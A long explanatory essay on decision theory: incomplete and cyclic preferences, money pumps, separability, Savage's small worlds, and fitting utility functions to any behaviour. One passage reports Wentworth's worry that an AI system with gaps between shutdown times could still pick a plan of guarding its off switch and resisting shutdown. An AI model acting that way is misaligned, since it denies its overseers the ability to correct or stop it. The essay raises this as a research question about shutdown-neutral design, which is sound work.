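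Petersen's results require preferences to satisfy only *Suzumura consistency*, not transitivity. Suzumura consistency means that no loop of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality demands no more. A system that meets this condition is safe from forcing pumps when there is no uncertainty about what its choices lead to, even if it never plans ahead. To avoid non-forcing pumps as well, Petersen's system compares whole plans. It excludes plans that are worse than another available plan, along with any that it considers exactly as good as an excluded one. When several plans remain, it avoids those that were worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage.

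Petersen proves that this rule makes a system invulnerable whether it makes a new plan at each step, works backwards from the last choice, or picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. The results also hold when events are uncertain, but if the system makes a new plan at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what the system intends to do afterwards.

In the pizza example, this leaves David and John free to adopt any of four simple plans or the contract with the random draw.

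| Plan | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both kinds of trade | 200 | 100 |
| Trade mushroom for anchovy only | 240 | 80 |
| Trade anchovy for pepperoni only | 140 | 220 |
| Accept both kinds of trade | 180 | 200 |
| Contract with a random draw | 220 | 120 |

The contract is better for both David and John than refusing every trade, so a committee that compares plans will never refuse every trade. But among the other four plans, whenever David prefers one to another, John prefers the reverse. Avoiding dominated plans therefore rules out only refusing every trade, and the committee still has gaps between the other four plans.

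Each remaining plan also maximises some weighted average of the two utility functions. Accepting both kinds of trade is best if David's weight is between one third and two thirds. Trading only mushroom for anchovy is best if his weight is higher, and trading only anchovy for pepperoni is best if it is lower. The contract ties for best if his weight is exactly two thirds. An observer who watched the committee carry out a plan could therefore fit a single utility function to its behaviour, but the weights would come from the plan the committee happened to choose.

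The remaining disagreement is about whether this counts as having a utility function. Wentworth replied to Petersen that once the system has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and for some purposes only its actions matter. He had in mind Thornley's proposal for making AI systems that don't resist being turned off, which gives them gaps between outcomes in which people shut them down at different times, so that they have no reason to spend effort on changing the time. If such a system could choose a plan that involved guarding its off switch and stick to it, the gaps would do little to prevent it from resisting shutdown. Petersen agreed that gaps alone aren't enough and said that the rest of Thornley's proposal is meant to exclude such plans.

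But he denied that choosing a plan reveals a preference for it. Petersen describes a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it might have gone to the water and may do so next time. Someone who inferred that the mule preferred hay could wrongly predict its next choice.

Unexpected offers can fill some gaps in a person's preferences. If the person who gave up A for B never expected an offer of A-minus, the rule requires them to refuse it, and from then on they will act as if they preferred B to A-minus. Petersen proves that this process has a limit when chance plays no part. No gaps get filled unless new options appear, and even then, the number of options that the system can't rank against each other permanently limits how many gaps get filled.

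Critics also argue that anyone who could build a system that follows Petersen's rule could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which wouldn't need the rule. Such a system might well be simpler. But this is a prediction about what designers or training methods will produce, and it no longer depends on the claim that gaps in preferences cause losses.

### Whose loss is it?

It isn't obvious that a money pump gives even someone with cyclic preferences a reason to change them. The AI researcher Katja Grace asks why someone with incoherent preferences should regard the lost money as a loss. Maurice would rather have the mountains and his $30 than the mountains alone, but he also thought each trade was worth $10. He can't keep all these preferences and be coherent. According to the argument, he should keep the one about money and give up one of the others, but it includes no reason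 why he shouldn't do the reverse.

Grace goes further with an example in which someone values an apple at both $1 and $2, and a loaf of bread at $2. The loaf is then worth both one apple and two. By chaining such comparisons, we can make almost anything equal in value to anything else. From this position, becoming more coherent and becoming less coherent both look like improvements. Grace notes that people seem to become more coherent over time, and asks for an explanation that would also apply to AI systems.

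One answer is that people need money to act on their other preferences. If the travel agent keeps taking Maurice's money, he will eventually be unable to buy a ticket to anywhere, whatever he thinks about his losses. A participant in the discussion of Thornley's argument therefore treats money pumps as a fact about survival rather than a rule of rationality. An agent can also get stuck without anyone exploiting it on purpose. For example, an agent with a cyclical preference for being near apples, bananas and carrots could walk between them forever if all three were in the same room.

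This answer limits the second premise of the coherence argument. Systems with cyclic preferences will tend to disappear or change only if their surroundings exploit them, and only if something, such as learning or competition, responds to the losses. A system can also easily limit its losses to those of a single cycle by noticing when it has returned to where it started and refusing to go round again.

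The answer also assumes that the system cares only about where it ends up, not how it gets there. Oliver Habryka, who defends the coherence argument, says he wouldn't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another straight back unless he really liked riding in taxis. For someone who does, the rides themselves can be worth the money. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point about preferences in general. A system that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future wastes resources by going through a series of trades that returns it to where it started. But if it also cares about acting in a certain way, it can admit that someone could exploit it and still want to behave as it does.

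### Other things a mind can grow into

These exchanges took place in the discussion of *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality. She asks whether every sufficiently capable mind would come to maximise a fixed utility function, or whether this is one of several stable patterns. People and language models sometimes act like utility maximisers, but they may be imitating a theory they have learned. Minds might get better at following whichever theory they believe in.

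Salamon tentatively offers an economy as an example of another pattern. It gets better at producing things without having a fixed utility function. Suppose a town will build either a mill or a theatre, and a farmer who wants the mill can outbid everyone else. If a flood is possible, the farmer spends most of his money on flood defences and can no longer outbid the others, so if no flood comes, the town builds the theatre. The town's choice in a dry year depends on whether a flood was possible. This violates independence, which requires the ranking of the mill and the theatre to stay the same when we mix both with the same chance of a flood.

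She admits that this is only a possible example, because she knows of no theory of how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders. But she adds that there is also no theory of how a utility maximiser would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind. Staying coherent may also take a lot of resources. A company that hires creative scientists may have to pay a lot to make sure they pursue only its goals, and may do better by letting them follow interests of their own.

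Byrnes thinks competition favours systems that care only about the distant future, because they will have more effect on it than systems that also care about other things. Salamon doubts that such a system would always create others like itself. A system that wanted only to explore a single branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, since it wouldn't have to supervise them as closely. Most of the resulting minds would then have different goals from the system that created them.

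### What the argument supports

The coherence argument has some force against cyclical preferences. A system with such preferences can face offers that guarantee it a loss even when it knows what is coming, and it can avoid the loss only by overriding one of its preferences. If it often meets such offers and can learn from them, we should expect it to stop acting on the whole cycle. But this doesn't determine which preference it will override, so we could know that Maurice will end up with a utility function without knowing where he will go on holiday.

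The argument supports a much weaker conclusion about gaps. A system with gaps must plan ahead or remember what it has turned down, and a committee that vetoes every disputed trade will miss gains that all its members want. Neither problem requires the system to rank law against music. A designer may still prefer complete preferences because they are simpler, but a capable system could keep its gaps indefinitely without losing anything by its own standards.

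## When the value of one thing depends on everything else

Someone can have no gaps or cycles in their preferences and still have no fixed value for a glass of wine. *Separability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Schwarz's textbook, describes a person who likes wine now and then but not every day. They want a glass tonight if yesterday and tomorrow are dry, but not if they are drinking on both of those days. They can still say which of two whole weeks they prefer, if both are described to them. Similarly, someone who is short of rent may want an extra hour of work if they have worked only a morning, but dread it at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

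Preferences like these needn't violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The theorem assigns numbers to outcomes, and an outcome can be a whole week. So this person can have a utility function for weeks even though they don't have one for glasses of wine.

### Complete outcomes

Suppose you care about only two things for their own sake, being free from pain and being admired, and each is all or nothing. There are then four complete outcomes, to which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives these utilities:

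| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

"In pain" is not a complete outcome, because it leaves open whether you are admired. We can still calculate a utility for it with a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s. If exactly one of S₁, S₂ and so on must be true, then

U(A) = U(A and S₁)·P(S₁ given A) + U(A and S₂)·P(S₂ given A) + … ,

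where P(S₁ given A) is how likely you think S₁ is if A is true. If you think you have an even chance of being admired when you are in pain, being in pain has a utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−5) = −2.

This number depends on your beliefs as well as your goals. A mountaineer might expect a 95% chance of admiration after a painful climb, but only a 10% chance after a painless one. The painful climb then has a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.7, and the painless one has a utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. The mountaineer would rather learn that the climb will hurt, even though they would prefer less pain whether or not anyone admired them.

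Only the utilities of complete outcomes are independent of beliefs. Schwarz calls the function that assigns them an *intrinsic utility function*, and any such function is compatible with any set of beliefs. In one of his examples, someone wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it when they hear that Bob will be there, and wants it again when they hear that there will be free beer. Their desire for the invitation changes twice, but what they ultimately care about may stay the same.

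### Two kinds of separability

We can also remove the influence of beliefs by holding everything else fixed. Suppose you are looking for a flat and care only about its size, location and rent. If you would choose a £400 flat over a £500 flat of the same size in the same location, you prefer the lower rent *conditional on* that size and location. If this holds for every size and location, your preference for the lower rent doesn't depend on the other features.

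Schwarz calls preferences *weakly separable* if the ranking of two outcomes that differ in only one feature never depends on the other features. The wine drinker's preferences aren't weakly separable if we treat each day as a feature. Neither are those of someone who wants four friends to be equally happy. This person prefers happiness levels of 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2, 8, but prefers 8, 8, 8, 8 to 8, 8, 8, 2. Whether they want the fourth friend at 2 or at 8 depends on how happy the other three are.

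Preferences can be weakly separable and still depend on the background in another way:

| Rent of both flats | Preferred flat | Rejected flat |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 50 m², central | 40 m², by the beach |
| £400 | 40 m², by the beach | 50 m², central |

Someone with these preferences may always prefer a larger flat to a smaller one in the same place at the same rent, and always prefer a lower rent for the same flat. But the rent affects which combination of size and location they prefer. *Strong separability* rules this out, because it requires that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on the features they share, however many other features they differ in.

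The difference matters because people often weigh options by scoring each feature and adding up the scores. A flat of 40 m² might get 1 for its size, 2 for its central location and −1 for its rent of £500, for a total of 2. No such scores fit the preferences in the table. Two flats with the same rent get the same score for it, so the rent can't affect which flat has the higher total. The first preference therefore fits only if 50 m² and a central location together score more than 40 m² and the beach, while the second fits only if they score less.

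### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability is essentially all that adding up requires. If preferences are complete and transitive, and at least three features matter, then there are scores V₁, V₂ and so on such that

U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

represents the preferences if and only if they are strongly separable.

*The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) states the theorem's technical conditions in a general form. The possible values of each feature must form a *connected* space, which roughly means that there are no gaps between them, as when a rent can be any amount between £400 and £500. Preferences must also be continuous, so that they don't jump when the features change by tiny amounts.

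If only two features matter, we need a further condition, such as *double cancellation*. Suppose (a, x) is at least as good as (b, y), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, x). If values add up, we can add these two comparisons. The scores for b and x appear on both sides and cancel, so (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, y). Strong separability doesn't guarantee this result when there are only two features.

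Yes-or-no features don't meet the condition about connected spaces, and for them strong separability isn't enough. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, mention a 1959 counterexample about probability that involves a set of five members. The same mathematics applies to preferences. Suppose someone packing a picnic ranks every possible selection from five items, and has these four preferences:

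| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Apples, cheese | Ham |
| Apples, ham | Bread, cheese |
| Cheese, ham | Apples, juice |
| Bread, juice | Apples, cheese, ham |

Each item appears equally often in the two columns. If each had a fixed value, the columns would have the same total, but every selection on the left is supposed to be worth more than the one beside it. Strong separability doesn't rule this out, because it only lets us add or remove the same items on both sides of one comparison, and the contradiction appears only when we add up all four. We can fill in the rest of the ranking so that it is complete, transitive and strongly separable, and it will still have no additive scores. According to Wakker, the exact conditions for finite sets form an infinite sequence of axioms, so they are hard to test.

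When Debreu's theorem applies and features vary finely enough, the total score is unique up to its zero point and unit. Schwarz notes that this suggests a reply to economists such as Pareto, who thought preferences reveal only an order. We could get a cardinal scale by looking at how people trade off features, without asking about gambles.

But this scale may be the wrong one for choosing between gambles. Schwarz imagines someone who cares only about wealth and height, and whose utility is the two numbers multiplied together. Adding the logarithms of wealth and height gives the same ranking, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose this person can choose between £2,000 with a height of 1 metre for certain, and a gamble with an even chance of £1,000 with 1 metre or £2,000 with 2 metres. If the products are their utilities, they should gamble, because the gamble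 averages 2,500 and the certain option gives 2,000. If the sums of logarithms are used instead, the two options are equally good.

Expected utility requires a different kind of separability. We can describe an action as a list of outcomes, one for each way the world might be. As *Separability* points out, expected utility is a sum over this list, so the value of an outcome in one state can't depend on what would have happened in another. The people in Allais's example violate this requirement. The wine drinker doesn't have to violate it, because it doesn't apply to the days within a single outcome. They can calculate expected utility from the utilities of whole weeks, even though the utility of a week isn't the sum of the utilities of its days.

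### The cost of losing it

A utility function becomes much harder to write down when we can't just add the values of separate features. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and if the combinations follow no pattern, each may need its own number. If we can add the values, we need at most 20 numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no" on each feature, or 10 if we count every "no" as zero.

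There are intermediate cases. If features affect one another only in pairs, we need 10 numbers for the single features and 45 for the pairs. If three features interact in arbitrary ways but the other seven are independent of them and of each other, we need 22 numbers: 8 for the combinations of the three and 14 for the rest. We can therefore represent a few interactions with few numbers, provided we know which features interact. If we don't know, we may have to ask about far more combinations to find out.

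### Organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point about goodness itself, rather than anyone's preferences. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes *organic unities*. One of his examples is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness may have little value without a beautiful object, but Moore thought the two together were very good.

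Suppose an unseen painting is worth 1, a person looking at a blank wall is worth 1, and the person looking at the painting is worth 10. Moore would say that the painting and the person are still worth 1 each, and that the remaining 8 belongs to the whole. Other philosophers would say that the painting itself is worth more when someone is looking at it. Both accounts give the same total, so we can't use the ranking of complete outcomes to determine which is right.

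Moore's account also shows that we can always write the value of a whole as a sum if we include the values of combinations as well as those of the parts. But this doesn't make the function simpler. With 10 yes-or-no features, we would need one number for the outcome in which every answer is "no", 10 for the single features and up to 1,013 for their combinations.

### Were the features badly chosen?

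Perhaps preferences seem inseparable only because we have listed the wrong features. Schwarz argues that if someone wants happiness for its own sake, more happiness should always be an improvement when everything else they care about stays the same. If it isn't, something they care about is probably missing from the list. For example, the person with four friends cares about equality as well as happiness, and the wine drinker cares about variety as well as wine.

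In the example of the flats, suppose the person wants to live by the beach in order to surf, and can afford lessons only if the rent is £400. Their list should then include surfing. Adding it would explain why the preference reverses, and would also predict that they will choose the beach flat at £500 if a friend offers to teach them for free. This is a good sign that surfing is one of their goals and not just something we added to fit the reversal.

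But Schwarz's argument supports weak separability more than strong separability, because it concerns a change in one feature while everything else stays the same. A larger central flat and a smaller one by the beach differ in both size and location, and it isn't obvious that the same combination must be better at every rent.

Adding features can also take us outside the scope of Debreu's theorem, which requires a ranking of every combination of features. If equality is a fifth feature beside the happiness of four friends, one combination has happiness levels of 2, 2, 2, 8 and perfect equality. This is impossible, so the person has no reason to rank it. We can still write their utility as a sum that includes a term for equality, but that term depends on all four friends' happiness. In the worst case, the extra feature is just a name for the whole outcome, which saves no numbers at all. (Very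 detailed outcomes can also make almost any behaviour fit some utility function, but that is a separate problem.)

### Savage's small worlds

In practice, nobody lists complete outcomes before making a decision. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called a simplified description of a decision a "small world" and contrasted it with the "grand world", which includes everything relevant. A consequence in the small world is really an action in the grand world, because its results depend on facts that the description leaves out.

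One of his examples involves a person who buys either a swimsuit or a tennis racket before a picnic with friends, without knowing where the picnic will be. We could treat "owning a racket" as a consequence and give it a utility. But this outcome includes playing tennis with friends as well as, in Savage's words, sitting on a "shadeless beach twiddling a brand-new tennis racket". Suppose the complete outcomes have these utilities:

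| Purchase | Picnic at the beach | Picnic by the tennis courts |
|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit | 10 | 1 |
| Racket | 0 | 9 |

If the person thinks there is a 60% chance that the picnic will be at the beach, the swimsuit has a utility of 6.4 and the racket 3.6. If they hear that the chance is only 40%, the swimsuit's utility falls to 4.6 and the racket's rises to 5.4. None of the four numbers in the table has changed, but someone who saw only the utilities of the two purchases might think the person had begun to like tennis more.

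A small world can also give misleading results without any change in beliefs. Savage showed that choices in a small world can satisfy all his axioms, and so yield utilities and probabilities, even if those probabilities don't match the person's beliefs. He called such a small world a *pseudo-microcosm*. If the probabilities do match, it is a *microcosm*.

Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance of rain tomorrow. An umbrella is worth 3 to them if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, and no umbrella is worth 0 either way. A ticket that gives them an umbrella only if it rains is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and one that gives them an umbrella only if it stays dry is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who assumes that an umbrella always has the same value will conclude that the person thinks rain is three times as likely as dry weather, which makes its probability 75%. That probability and a utility of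 2 for the umbrella reproduce the values of both tickets exactly. But the observer will expect the person to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains. If a dollar is worth the same to them in any weather, they will pay at most 50 cents.

Savage's condition for avoiding this error is that for any two consequences f and g in the small world, and any event B in it that has some chance of happening,

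E(f − g given B) = E(f − g),

where E is the expected utility in the grand world. In other words, the difference in value between two consequences must be the same, on average, whatever happens in the small world. With the umbrella, the difference is 3 if it rains but 2 overall, so the condition fails.

The condition seems safe to assume in a lottery. The ticket drawn decides whether someone gets a new car, but it doesn't affect how much they would enjoy having one. For most other decisions, it is hard to check the condition without knowing a lot about the grand world, and a small world was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Savage thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead people, but he called the lack of a practical test "ground for caution". Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his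 theory outside small worlds, though many of his successors treat it as the rational way to make every choice.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, draws a stronger conclusion. In his view, people construct small worlds to make judgements of probability and utility, and an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares their decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. This comparison is convincing in some cases, but a different kind of argument is better in others.

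Making the outcomes more complete to solve this problem causes trouble for Savage's own method. To measure a utility for each consequence, he needs to suppose that the same consequence could occur in any state of the world. This makes less sense the more an outcome includes about its circumstances. Gaifman and Liu object that some consequences can't occur in some states. Someone making an omelette from five good eggs and a sixth that may be rotten would have to consider getting a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. The person at the beach without a swimsuit would have to consider having a refreshing swim anyway.

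Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's method needs much less than this. It needs only two consequences, one better than the other, that could each occur in every state. We can then assign utilities to all the other consequences that can occur, as long as each action has only finitely many possible results. We no longer have to imagine impossible omelettes, but a consequence must still have the same utility in every state where it occurs, so its description must include whatever affects its value.

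### When a local utility function is enough

A utility function that covers only part of the world is reliable as long as the rest doesn't change. For example, a tenant whose employer will pay exactly £500 a month for rent can assign utilities to combinations of flat size and location, even if the ranking would be different at £400. These utilities are conditional on the allowance, and become unreliable only if the employer changes it.

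When other things may vary, we can rank a set of options separately from them only if the ranking stays the same however they vary. Another chapter called *Separability*, published by Cambridge University Press, gives a general rule for simplifying decisions in this way. It says we can evaluate just part of the world that would result from each option if this ranks the options in the same order as evaluating the whole. A student who ranks university courses one at a time and signs up for the top four breaks this rule if two of them cover the same material. Each course may be excellent, but the second adds little once the student has taken the first.

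Choosing between gambles requires more than a stable ranking. Having an umbrella is better than not having one in any weather, so their ranking never changes. But the size of the advantage depends on the weather, so a local function that gives the umbrella a single utility of 2 misvalues bets that involve rain. It is reliable only for gambles whose outcomes don't depend on the weather, such as a raffle with an umbrella as the prize.

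When a local function fails, we can often include a little more of the world instead of all of it. We can assign the wine drinker's utilities to whole weeks if what they drink this week doesn't affect how they rank the possibilities for the next. Weeks may be only approximately separable, since the last day of one can affect preferences about the first day of the next, and months would be better. For a decision such as whether to emigrate, which affects a person's work, friendships, language and safety, there may be no smaller unit that is separable from the rest. We can then assign utilities only to whole states of the world. No one can list all of these, so a person who has to decide must rely on something other than complete descriptions.

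## When a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

The wine drinker has a fixed utility for a whole week, but not for a glass of wine. We can fit a utility function to almost any pattern of choice in this way, by including more in the description of an outcome. If the description can include everything the system itself does, this always works, even for things that don't seem to want anything.

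### A utility function for every policy

A *history* is the full sequence of events that a system lives through, including its own actions. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the system's next action, given the history so far. For any policy π, define

u(h) = 1 if the system acts as π prescribes throughout the history h, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces only histories with a utility of 1, however its surroundings behave, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so π maximises expected utility. A policy that departs from π with probability p has an expected utility of 1 − p, so the only other policies that match π are those that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

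Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applies this to a robot that only twitches. If every history in which the robot always twitches is worth 1 and every other history is worth 0, the robot maximises utility perfectly. Shah used the example to reply to the coherence argument. Even if every capable system maximises the expected value of some utility function, so does this robot, which doesn't try to gather resources or protect its power supply. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah.

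The function has to score whole histories rather than single steps. Suppose the robot instead gets 1 for every twitch, and the ceiling will crush it after its third twitch unless it spends one step moving aside, which would let it twitch ten more times. The best policy is now to move aside, but the robot doesn't. A clever system that wanted as many twitches as possible might also stockpile spare parts. Both functions fit the robot equally well as long as the ceiling holds and nobody offers it spare parts.

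If a random number generator controls a robot's motors, the robot's policy is a mixture of fixed policies. Its expected utility is the average of theirs, so no utility function makes it better than all of them. We can still fit a function after the robot has acted, by giving 1 to whatever it did. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe, since each one maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

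Functions like these lack what makes a utility function useful, which is that a few numbers determine many preferences. With ten outcomes, for example, ten numbers are enough to settle all 45 pairwise comparisons and rank the infinitely many gambles among them. But we can't write down the function for a policy until we know what the policy prescribes in every situation, so the function can't predict anything new.

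Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because people can report preferences between lotteries that nobody will ever offer, and those reports can violate the axioms. The construction shows only that a system's actions never prove that it violates the axioms if outcomes can be whole histories.

### Why nobody gets caught in a cycle

An older form of the argument appears in *Rational preference* (1996), by the philosopher James Dreier. Suppose someone chooses X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. These choices look like a cycle, but the Y they rejected differs from the Y they later chose, because it was offered at a different time and alongside a different alternative. If we count these as two outcomes, and do the same for X and Z, the cycle disappears. Dreier concludes that behaviour alone cannot reveal intransitive preferences.

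Maurice could defend himself like this. He thinks that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains, but not if he has turned down Rome. With two outcomes in place of one, his choices fit a utility function:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| The mountains | 1 |
| Home, having turned down the mountains | 0 |

Maurice still chooses Rome over the mountains, home over Rome, and the mountains over home.

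The table also ranks one way of staying at home above the other, and nobody could offer Maurice that choice. Dreier calls such a preference "impractical", because no behaviour could reveal it. His solution is to ask Maurice. If Maurice says he never distinguished the two, his preferences were inconsistent after all. This may work for a person who answers honestly, but not for the twitching robot, which cannot answer.

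### Allais's choices, redescribed

The same method works on the independence axiom. In Allais's example of the 100 tickets, the options pay as follows:

| | 1 ticket | 33 tickets | 66 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

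Many people choose the safe option first and the risky option second. The two choices differ only in what the 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. Independence therefore implies that those tickets shouldn't affect how a person ranks the options.

Now suppose that winning nothing feels much worse to someone who has just given up a certain $2,400. We can treat "nothing after giving up a certainty" as a separate outcome. Let each $100 be worth 1, ordinary "nothing" be worth 0, and the new outcome be worth −10. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 24 and the risky one is worth

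0.01 × (−10) + 0.33 × 25 + 0.66 × 24 = 23.99.

In the second choice, there was no certainty to give up. The safer option has an expected utility of 0.34 × 24 = 8.16, and the riskier one 0.33 × 25 = 8.25. So this person maximises expected utility by choosing as Allais described. Independence no longer links the two choices, because the single losing ticket leads to a different outcome in each.

We could have split a different outcome instead. Suppose "nothing" is always worth 0, but a guaranteed $2,400 is worth 24.1 instead of 24 because it brings peace of mind. The first risky option is worth 24.09, so both choices stay the same.

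These two explanations make different predictions. Suppose someone can choose between $2,400 for certain and a new gamble that pays nothing on 10 of the 100 tickets and a prize on the other 90. If losing after giving up a certainty is worth −10, the prize must be at least $2,778 for the gamble to be worth taking. If certainty brings peace of mind, $2,678 is enough. So we can test a redescription if we fix it in advance and keep it for later choices. The theory becomes empty only if we are allowed to split an outcome again whenever someone's answer doesn't fit.

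It also matters whether the theory is meant to describe people or advise them. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was concerned with "the rational man" rather than "the real man". Allais offered his example as an argument about how it is reasonable to choose. A psychologist can test whether people who lose this way really feel worse, but the result wouldn't settle whether the feeling is a good reason to turn down a gamble.

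### Outcomes that it is rational to tell apart

To limit this splitting, John Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Allais's two kinds of "nothing" are then different outcomes only if it is rational to think winning nothing is worse after giving up a certain prize. If it is, the choices satisfy independence; otherwise, they violate it. Likewise, Maurice's defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about having turned down the mountains when he is at home either way.

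This gives the axioms content again, but anyone applying them must first judge which preferences are rational. Many decision theorists wanted to avoid such judgements. On their view, which goes back to David Hume, no preference is irrational on its own, and rationality only forbids inconsistent combinations of preferences. Broome argues against this view that, without some limit on splitting outcomes, every combination is consistent.

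One reply is that decision theory assumes that a description of the options includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and provides no way to check whether the description is right. Maurice's preferences are then consistent if he cares about cowardice, whether or not he should. Another reply is to stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality does not always require transitivity.

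Broome's rule is less helpful for predicting what a machine will do. A badly trained machine could care about twitching for its own sake, even though this may be irrational. If we refuse to distinguish histories by how many twitches they contain, we will misdescribe such a machine, even if the refusal would be sensible for a person.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Amartya Sen described sensible choices that conflict with an even more basic assumption, that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. A polite guest who can take the last apple in a fruit basket or take nothing will take nothing, but would take an apple if there were two. A utility function for "an apple" and "nothing" can't reproduce both choices, because taking nothing would have to rank above taking an apple when there is one apple and below it when there are two.

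In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than going home. But if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person goes home.

The examples need different treatment. The guest cares about leaving an apple for others, so "taking the last apple" is a different outcome from "taking one of two". The person invited to tea may want the same things whether or not the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The offer changes what they believe about the acquaintance, and so what they expect tea to be like. "Having tea" is not a complete outcome, because it could go in different ways, so its expected utility can fall while the utilities of complete outcomes stay the same.

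We could cover all such cases by including the menu in the description of every option. An apple chosen from a basket of one would then be a different option from an apple chosen from a basket of two. But each option would appear on only one menu, so no choice could conflict with any other. Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone. We also need to know something about the person's aims or the social rules they follow, such as the rule against taking the last apple.

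In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) assess redescription using Sen's examples, Allais's, and Daniel Ellsberg's paradox about bets with unknown odds. They treat some of these as serious challenges to the axioms as rules of rationality, not just as evidence of human error.

Expected utility theory makes definite claims about behaviour when outcomes are coarse, such as sums of money or pieces of fruit, but many of those claims are false. If the description of an outcome also includes the whole history and the menu of available options, the theory fits any behaviour and therefore implies nothing about it.

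Some theorists keep coarse outcomes and change the formula, for example by adding a term for regret. Schwarz would rather keep the formula and restrict the utility function. Richard Pettigrew has done this with a theory of Lara Buchak's in which a person's attitude to risk affects how much bad results count. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and Schwarz allows that they may be right for some purposes.

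### Restricting what the function may depend on

One contributor to the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers three restrictions on the utility function and finds a problem with each. Requiring the function to be simple may exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to depend only on the state of the world also excludes them, because people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring it to make sense to humans excludes an AI system built to develop the values of an octopus.

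Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from numerical rewards, use a more exact restriction. A *Markov reward* depends only on the machine's current state and action, not on how it reached that state. The machine maximises the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms in turn and goes left or right in each. We want exactly two policies to be optimal, "left then right" and "right then left". Each policy's value is a reward for its choice in the first room plus a reward for its choice in the second. The two policies we want contain one left turn and one right turn in each room between them, and so do the two we don't want. Therefore

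V(left, right) + V(right, left) = V(left, left) + V(right, right).

If both policies on the left-hand side are optimal, each has the highest possible value. The two policies on the right-hand side have the same total, and neither can exceed that value, so they are optimal too. Equivalently, going left and going right must both be optimal in each room, and a Markov reward can't prevent the robot from combining them freely. Letting the two good policies differ slightly in value doesn't help, because if both were better than both bad ones, the left-hand side would be larger than the right, but the two sides are equal.

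The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which uses it to prove a general result. The result covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some unranked, and a similar ranking of histories of a fixed length. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the machine's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward makes all four better than every other policy.

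These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets whose policies differed more from each other were less likely to have one.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method for deciding whether a suitable reward exists and constructing one if it does. The method calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state and takes each action there, and does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It then looks for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours, which is enough to make them better than every other unacceptable policy. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several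 environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

The restriction doesn't exclude the twitching robot, though. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a Markov reward can make any single policy that depends only on the current state optimal. The reward is +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other, so the robot's behaviour is optimal if twitching earns +1 and everything else earns −1. Markov rewards can't represent some patterns across several policies or some policies that depend on the past, but they can represent pointless behaviour.

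### A fifth axiom

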